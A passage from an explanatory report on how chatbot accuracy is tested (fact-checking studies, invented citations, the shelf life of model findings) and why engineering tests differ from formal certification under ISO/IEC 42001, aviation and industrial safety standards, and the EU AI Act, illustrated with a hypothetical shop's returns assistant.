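Thirty questions are too few to compare the products reliably. A chatbot that debunked three-quarters of 30 stories could have a true rate between about 57% and 87%. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its poor result is based on no more than 14 summaries. Google objected that some of the "failed" answers included useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. Microsoft responded by no longer showing summaries for the failed queries. That protects people who ask those exact questions, but repeating the test with the same queries would now exaggerate the improvement.

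### The same question every day

In most of these tests, each question is asked only once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

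Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind the sensitive questions Full Fact chose. But some chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as current, much as Brindle's assistant did with its 2024 returns policy. Several presented a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four. The chatbots also credited sources unevenly, and in a few cases they changed their answers from one day to the next.

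Full Fact (2026) reported less encouraging results in August, when it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. So an assistant may not find or use a published correction, even if the correction makes a good answer more likely.

### Right answers with bad sources

A study from August 2026 shows how far the accuracy of chatbots' answers can differ from how well their sources support them. According to Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники*, which relays a Fox News report, researchers asked the paid versions of four chatbots 100 questions about divisive subjects such as abortion, guns and COVID-19, and requested sources. ChatGPT correctly identified 94% of the claims meant to expose right-wing misconceptions and 75% of those meant to expose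 left-wing ones. Gemini and Claude showed a similar gap, while Grok did better on the claims about left-wing misconceptions.

The citations were much worse. The researchers judged only 46% of the 419 to be valid and to support the stated conclusion. The rate was 57% for ChatGPT, 49% for Gemini, 44% for Claude and 32% for Grok. About a quarter of the cited pages (104) did not exist. Of the remaining citations, only about 61% met both criteria.

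A quarter is a surprisingly high share of missing pages for 2026, well above the 3% to 13% that Rao and colleagues counted as invented. The chatbots may sometimes have answered without searching and produced addresses from memory. The checking method could also have raised the figure, since some sites block automated visits. Zakon.kz doesn't name the researchers or explain how they decided that a page didn't exist, so the figure deserves less weight than those from studies with a published method.

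### How long a finding lasts

The results above may already be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the models' results to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of that period. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the effect was left.

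By this rule, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger. Those that expired were mostly simple failures, such as miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, and giving up a right answer when the user objects. Invented software package names and errors on niche subjects had only weakened. One of the findings that became stronger was that models used as judges favor their own writing, which is a problem for anyone who scores assistants with a related model.

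One of the expired findings dates from 2023, when researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some other models still did.

A finding can count as "expired" while the problem persists. If the measure is the share of invented references, the finding would expire even if the trend still predicted that 11% of references, a fifth of 55%, were invented. The effect can also remain strong in some individual models after the finding expires. The original prompts had also been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on them.

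The work is not peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, says the researchers posted it on a website instead, and suggests that months of review would probably have made the results stale. He has a point, but how they chose the 50 findings and fitted the trends still needs an outside check.

An audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*, found that invented references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. In UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, attributes the rise to wider use of language models, including older ones.

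These trends are compatible. If new models invent a tenth as many references per paper but 20 times as many authors use them, the total still doubles. Papers also take months to appear, so those published in early 2026 reflect models from 2025.

Counts of invented references depend heavily on the method. The *Lancet* team found 4,046 among 97 million references over three years, whereas *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone from a slightly larger collection. Much of the gap may be because the second collection includes preprints and the *Lancet* team counted a reference only if its title was missing from all four databases it searched.

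### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Test | When | What the testers asked | Products | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 2024 | 202 legal questions, some with traps | Three legal tools and GPT-4 | Answers that were false or wrongly claimed a source's support | 17% and 33% for the two leading legal tools |
| Wu and colleagues | Published 2025 | 800 medical questions | Seven models | Answers not fully supported by their sources | 50–90% |
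| Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar | March 2025 | Identify 200 articles from excerpts | Eight search tools | Queries answered wrongly | Over 60% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | 2025 | News questions in 18 countries | Four assistants | Answers with at least one significant problem | 45% |
| Vals AI | October 2025 | About 200 legal questions | Three legal tools and ChatGPT | Overall score for quality | 74–78% |
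| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice news questions | Six chatbots | Right option chosen | 69–96% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 100 news questions with a false premise | Four chatbots | Right option chosen | 19–70% |
| Full Fact | Ten weeks, published 2026 | 22 questions, repeated daily | Leading chatbots | No single percentage | Mixed |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 2026 | 30 questions from state propaganda | Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries | False stories debunked | About 75% for chatbots |
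| Study relayed by Zakon.kz | August 2026 | 100 questions on divisive subjects | Four paid chatbots | Citations that were valid and gave support | 46% |
| Queen and Zou | Published November 2026 | Tests from 50 earlier findings | 20 models | Findings with at most a fifth of the effect left | 44% |

Some of these percentages count successes and others count failures. Whether they count claims or answers matters just as much. An assistant whose sources support 90% of its claims can still give many answers that contain an unsupported claim, so it can look much better when claims are counted than when answers are.

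The questions differ even more. The Tow Center used excerpts that Google could find easily, while Magesh's team included trick questions. The table therefore isn't evidence that assistants went from 45% faulty answers in 2025 to 5% in 2026. The 45% includes poor attribution and missing context in free-form answers, while the 5% is the share of multiple-choice questions that the best chatbot got wrong.

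The four tests are also less independent of one another than of the vendors, because they share authors. Suzgun worked on the legal and news studies, and Zou co-authored the medical study, the news study and the shelf-life analysis. Agreement among these four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four studies by unconnected teams, though shared methods aren't a fault in themselves.

### What has improved, and what has improved less

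The biggest improvement has probably been in citing sources that exist, at least among the leading models. Queen and Zou used the old prompts on new models, which is the right way to measure change, and the drop from 55% is too large to dismiss. In Onweller's test of research reports, nearly all links from the leading providers' models opened. The main evidence against this improvement is the missing pages reported in the August study, whose method is unclear.

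Answers to simple questions about recent events have improved too. In 2022 the best systems got roughly 60% right on RealTimeQA, a weekly test drawn from English-language news quizzes, and by 2024 they had reached the low 80s. Suzgun and colleagues offer these scores as a rough comparison with the 95% in their own test, which used questions from the same day's news and asked about finer details. The improvement may therefore be larger than the difference in scores.

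It is harder to tell whether citations have become better at supporting claims, because none of these teams repeated the same test on successive generations of products. In 2025, the sources cited by GPT-4o with search supported about 70% of its medical statements. In 2026, Onweller and colleagues found support for 39% to 77% of the facts in reports by the large providers' models, and the August researchers accepted 46% of citations. The tests used different methods, so these figures don't prove that nothing has improved. Even when a link opens, readers still have good reason to check whether the page supports the claim.

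The models still handle false premises poorly when the mistake is small and nobody has written about it. Their high scores on breaking news apply mainly to stories that several well-indexed outlets have covered. They did worse on village-level incidents and local administration, and Full Fact found them repeating false claims that were still circulating. Brindle's returns policy is more like the local stories, since few pages mention it and only one is current. A chatbot's 95% accuracy on BBC headlines is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the shop's assistant will be.

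## How engineering practice differs from formal certification

Suppose Brindle's manager likes the new version's test results and wants to put "certified accurate" in the chat window. Her own engineers' tests can't make that true, because only an independent body can certify a product. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), that body must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. Brindle's own statement that its assistant meets a standard would only be a declaration.

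### What a certificate needs

A certificate needs a standard with requirements that someone else can check. "Gives accurate answers" is too vague, but "in a random sample of last month's chats, labelled by these rules, at most 1% of answers contain an unsupported claim" would work.

Formal certification also has to define what is being certified. For an assistant, that means the dated model, instructions, index, tools and checker, along with the uses the certificate covers. A certificate for questions about returns wouldn't cover a customer's question about whether she can use a drill in the rain.

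A competent independent body then gathers evidence, reviews it and decides whether the object meets the requirements. If it does, the body issues the certificate and later repeats parts of the assessment. ISO calls this repetition surveillance. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the object no longer qualifies. For Brindle, surveillance might mean a fresh sample every month and a retest whenever the shop changes its model.

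Accreditation is a formal statement by another body that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO neither certifies nor accredits. According to ISO, it issues no certificates, so a claim to be "certified by ISO" is always false.

Hiring an outsider isn't enough to make an assessment independent. If a consultant runs Brindle's internal audits on the shop's behalf and under its control, ISO still counts them as the shop's own work. ISO also notes that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

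### How other kinds of assurance compare

| Method | Who judges | What it can show | After the assistant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The company's own staff | How often one version failed on the chosen questions | Staff rerun the tests |
| One-off outside audit | An outside auditor | Whether the assistant met stated criteria on that date | Nobody has to return |
| Assurance case | The people who write and review it | Whether the evidence adds up to a stated claim | The writers revise every step that relied on the changed part |
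| Mathematical proof | A mathematician or a proof-checking program | That a program has an exactly defined property for all permitted inputs | Changed code needs a new proof |
| Certification | An independent, competent body | That a defined object meets a standard | The body reassesses it, or suspends or withdraws the certificate |

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim. Pan and colleagues propose one for AI systems, called a "reliability case". It sets out the intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measures, tests, monitoring, limits, and changes that require new evidence.

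Suppose Brindle claims that its assistant never pays a refund for goods sent back after day 30. The argument might be that every refund goes through one payment program, that this program rejects late returns, and that the assistant has no other access to money. The evidence would be the program's tests and the list of the assistant's permissions. Writing this down exposes assumptions, such as that the delivery dates in the order lookup are accurate. But a persuasive argument can still be flawed, so someone other than its author should look for flaws.

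Brindle could go further and use formal verification to prove that the payment program rejects late returns. A proof would cover every combination of dates, whereas tests try only some. In *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on life-critical systems such as those in civil aircraft, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. A short program with a fixed rule about dates suits it well.

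Nobody can prove in the same way that the assistant's answers are true, because no mathematical definition of a true answer covers every question a customer might type. A proof also doesn't show that the rule it starts from is correct. If Brindle extends the returns period to 45 days and forgets to update the payment program, the program will keep enforcing the old limit, exactly as proved.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies management, not answers

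The best-known AI certificate is awarded to organizations that meet ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as the first management system standard for AI. The standard sets requirements for the policies, objectives and processes by which an organization manages its AI, and follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. ISO says it provides a way to manage risks and opportunities across an organization "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

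Brindle could therefore hold a valid certificate on the day its assistant wrongly tells a customer "60 days". The auditors would check whether the shop assesses risks, assigns responsibility, monitors its systems and corrects its mistakes. Good management should make such errors rarer and get them corrected sooner, but the certificate doesn't include an error rate.

The certificate may also cover less than a reader expects. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, certification can be limited to a single department. A new company may even be able to get certified before it is fully operational if it can show that the procedures and policies exist, so the certificate could be issued before the assistant has answered any customers.

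A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), covers the bodies that issue these certificates. It bars them from giving a client AI consulting or carrying out its internal audits, even under another name. Auditors need at least 24 hours of audit training and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI (the wording leaves some doubt about whether that year is additional). If a client withholds source code or data as confidential, the body must decide whether it can still audit properly, and if it can't, it must postpone the audit.

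These rules guard against the more obvious conflicts of interest, though the client still chooses and normally pays its certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 still allows certifiers to offer public courses with generic content, and to make preliminary visits solely to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. On its *ISO/IEC 42001* page, BSI offers the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate.

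Every management certificate must state that it does not authorize labelling products, processes or services. A "Certified accurate" label in Brindle's chat window would therefore contradict the certificate. ISO does allow a separate scheme to certify products, and that scheme can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating checks. It would still need its own requirements for the assistant's answers.

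### What aviation and industrial safety ask for

Aviation shows how much more formal certification requires than ordinary engineering practice. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for aircraft software, assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst possible consequence of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level D has 26 objectives. Level A has 71, and someone independent of the developer must verify 30 of them.

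The developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "pay if the drill is unused and the return is on time", three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails and one where only the second fails.

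A language model doesn't fit this method. The ordinary code that runs the model has few decisions, so a handful of questions might exercise nearly all of it. But the answers depend on billions of numbers set in training, and no engineer can identify which ones implement "quote the current policy".

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as a control that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, for a safety function. The target failure range for each level depends on whether the function is needed more than once a year.

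| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure when needed (at most once a year) | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour (more frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

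These targets apply to the complete function, including hardware. Engineers can estimate how fast hardware wears out, but a software fault is a design mistake. For software, the standard therefore prescribes development and checking methods that get stricter with each level, so good benchmark scores would not qualify an assistant for a SIL.

### Why clean tests cannot prove that failures are very rare

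Suppose Brindle wants to show that its assistant makes a dangerous mistake, such as giving unsafe advice about a drill, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. If each answer fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding no failures in 30,000 representative answers would be just under 5%. So if Brindle checks that many and finds none, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. At four minutes per answer, checking 30,000 takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

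Thirty thousand answers are enough only if none of them is a failure. If one is, the total needed rises to about 47,000. This will often happen even with a good assistant. One that fails once in 20,000 answers, half the allowed rate, would get through 30,000 without a failure only 22% of the time. And if the provider updates the model after answer 29,000, the earlier answers come from a system that customers no longer use. Brindle may then have to start again, unless it can show that the change doesn't affect this kind of mistake.

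Rabanser and colleagues give a much stricter target for aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates this low. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling number of failures as engineers fix faults, don't remove the need for excessive testing.

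Adding a second, separately written program does not solve the problem either. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But if a tenth of one program's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such low rates. An assistant and its checker may not fail independently either, since both may misread a policy in the same way.

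Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose Brindle starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n answers without a failure, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is about one half. After 30,000 clean answers, Brindle would have only an even chance that the next 30,000 are clean, and a 37% chance of a clean month of 50,000. For a 95% chance of a clean month, it would need about 950,000 clean answers first. A shop with good reason to expect a lower failure rate could start from a more favorable assumption, but then much of its confidence would come from that reason and not from the tests.

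### Replies to the argument

In practice, few assistants need failure rates that low. Showing that fewer than 1% of answers fail takes about 300 trials without a failure, or 20 hours of checking, and nothing in the 1993 papers makes that infeasible.

Engineers can also concentrate testing on the risky cases. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers deliberately add faults, hostile inputs or difficult conditions. Suppose only 1% of Brindle's questions are about using tools safely, and dangerous advice can occur only there. Then 300 answers to representative tool-safety questions, none of them dangerous, support a limit of 1% on dangerous answers to those questions, or 1 in 10,000 overall. This takes far fewer tests than sampling from all questions, but it depends on the claim that the other 99% are harmless, which someone has to defend, perhaps in an assurance case.

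Large providers can instead reply that 30,000 answers is a small sample for them because they handle so many chats. But they still have to recognize the failures. If an automatic checker catches only 80% of them, the provider needs 37,500 answers without a flag. If the checker always misses one kind of failure, no number of unflagged answers can show that this kind is rare.

Aviation engineers argue that careful development works even when nobody can measure the result. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) cites the large volume of safety-critical software in use as evidence for such methods. It adds that these methods give engineers no figure to enter in a fault tree, which combines the chances of individual failures into the chance of an accident, and calls this omission "not entirely benign". The record is impressive, but it comes from software whose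 code people can read and trace to requirements, so it can't simply be applied to language models.

Brindle's best response is probably to rely less on the model. If a small, well-tested program caps refunds and checks dates, a rare bad decision by the assistant does little harm. The shop can then limit its strict claim to the program, since it can prove something about how the program behaves.

### What the EU AI Act requires

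The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. The Act lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It exempts some systems that only do minor tasks in these areas. AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, is also high-risk if the law on that product requires an outside assessment.

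An assistant that answers questions about returning drills is not on the list, though the same model would be part of a listed system if Brindle used it to rank job applicants.

A high-risk system must automatically log events over its lifetime, and the companies that provide and use it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. It must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act sets no percentage, but the instructions for use must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. A buyer could then at least ask about definitions and baselines, as with any claimed gain.

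For most of the listed uses, providers may do the conformity assessment themselves. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers may do so only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment required by the law on that product. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system has to assess it again.

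A high-risk assistant can carry the CE mark without any outsider having tested it. ISO calls the result of a self-assessment a declaration, even though the law requires the assessment and sets penalties for getting it wrong.

Legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Assessors may need the extra time. AIQI Consortium said, in an undated answer that may no longer hold, that it knew of no notified bodies under the Act, because most member states had not yet appointed the authorities that designate them.

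An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that an AI system complies with the EU AI Act either. AIQI Consortium explains that the standard concentrates on an organization's practices, while the Act targets individual systems. The Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), has published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. But a product that meets a European standard is presumed to comply with EU law only if the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

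Certifying a product requires someone to set a standard, decide that a particular version meets it and keep checking. In the United States, neither Illinois' required audits, which begin in 2028, nor a place on California's register of AI auditors certifies a product.

### Accuracy claims without a certificate

Consumer law limits what a company can claim about its product's accuracy, even if the company certifies nothing. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose product uses generative AI to summarize patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

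Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor assess the product and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. Supporting the advertised rate with failure-free trials alone would take about 300,000 summaries. Checking them at four minutes each would take people 20,000 hours, and a medical summary could easily take longer than four minutes.

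In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and its underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing. The order forbids Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

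Workado's product was a detector, but a company could easily make the same mistake with an assistant by testing it on one kind of material and advertising the score as if it applied to everything. Both cases ended in agreements rather than a court's judgment after trial, so they are better guides to what regulators will challenge than to exactly what the law requires.

### Whether to certify assistants

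One argument for certification is that buyers usually can't test an assistant properly. A small business can't label thousands of answers or see how a vendor chose its questions. A certification body could keep its questions secret, count right, wrong and declined answers by the same rules for every vendor, and share the results of one expensive test with all its customers. Surveillance after certification might catch a decline in quality that the vendor's own tests miss, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues observe that certification in safety-critical fields requires consistent behavior, limits on the severity of failures and predictable decline under stress, and a certifier could require the same of assistants.

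The first argument against formal certification is that there is no adequate standard to certify against. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main problems of AI reliability. AIQI Consortium says that no widely adopted standard fully addresses drift in performance when a company retrains a model or changes the underlying technology. A certification body could use a poor standard, but vendors would then tune their products to pass it.

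Frequent updates make this worse. If every update needs a new assessment, Brindle might leave a known fault in place for weeks to preserve its certificate. Without reassessment, the certificate soon describes an outdated version of the assistant. The delay is acceptable in aviation because the software changes slowly and failures can kill people, but it is harder to justify for a shop that rebuilds its index every week.

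A certificate can also mislead customers, who may read it as a promise about the answer in front of them and check even less than they do now. This risk is greatest for a management certificate, which doesn't cover individual answers.

The objections apply most strongly to a general certificate of accuracy for assistants, which does look premature, and much less to a narrow one. A certification body could certify that Brindle's payment program enforces the refund rules, or that a fixed version of the assistant meets a stated error rate on questions about returns, with a short expiry date. For other uses, a buyer would probably learn more from dated test results with published methods than from a certification mark.

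### What a company may truthfully say

Truthful wording names the object, the date and the judge.

| After | Brindle may say | Brindle may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | "On the same 500 customer questions, the new version made 45 errors and the old one 60. We chose the questions and marked the answers." | "Independently proven" or "certified" |
| An outside audit | "This auditor tested the 1 August version against these criteria. Here is the full report." | "Audited", with no date, version or criteria, or any suggestion that later versions passed |
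| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | "This body has certified that our AI management system for customer service meets ISO/IEC 42001." | "ISO-certified assistant" or "certified accurate" |
| Product certification, if a suitable scheme exists | "This body has certified this version for questions about returns, under this standard, until this date." | "Every answer is correct" |

Where the company puts its certification statement also matters. Under European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging*, a company may not put its management system's certification mark on packaging such as tomato cans and milk bottles, and certification bodies must have rules for any written statement there. A mark beside every answer in a chat window would create the same false impression that somebody had certified the product. Brindle would do better to put the statement on its company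 page, with the name of the certification body and the scope of the certificate. A customer who suspects that the claim is false can then complain to that body, which is where ISO directs such complaints.
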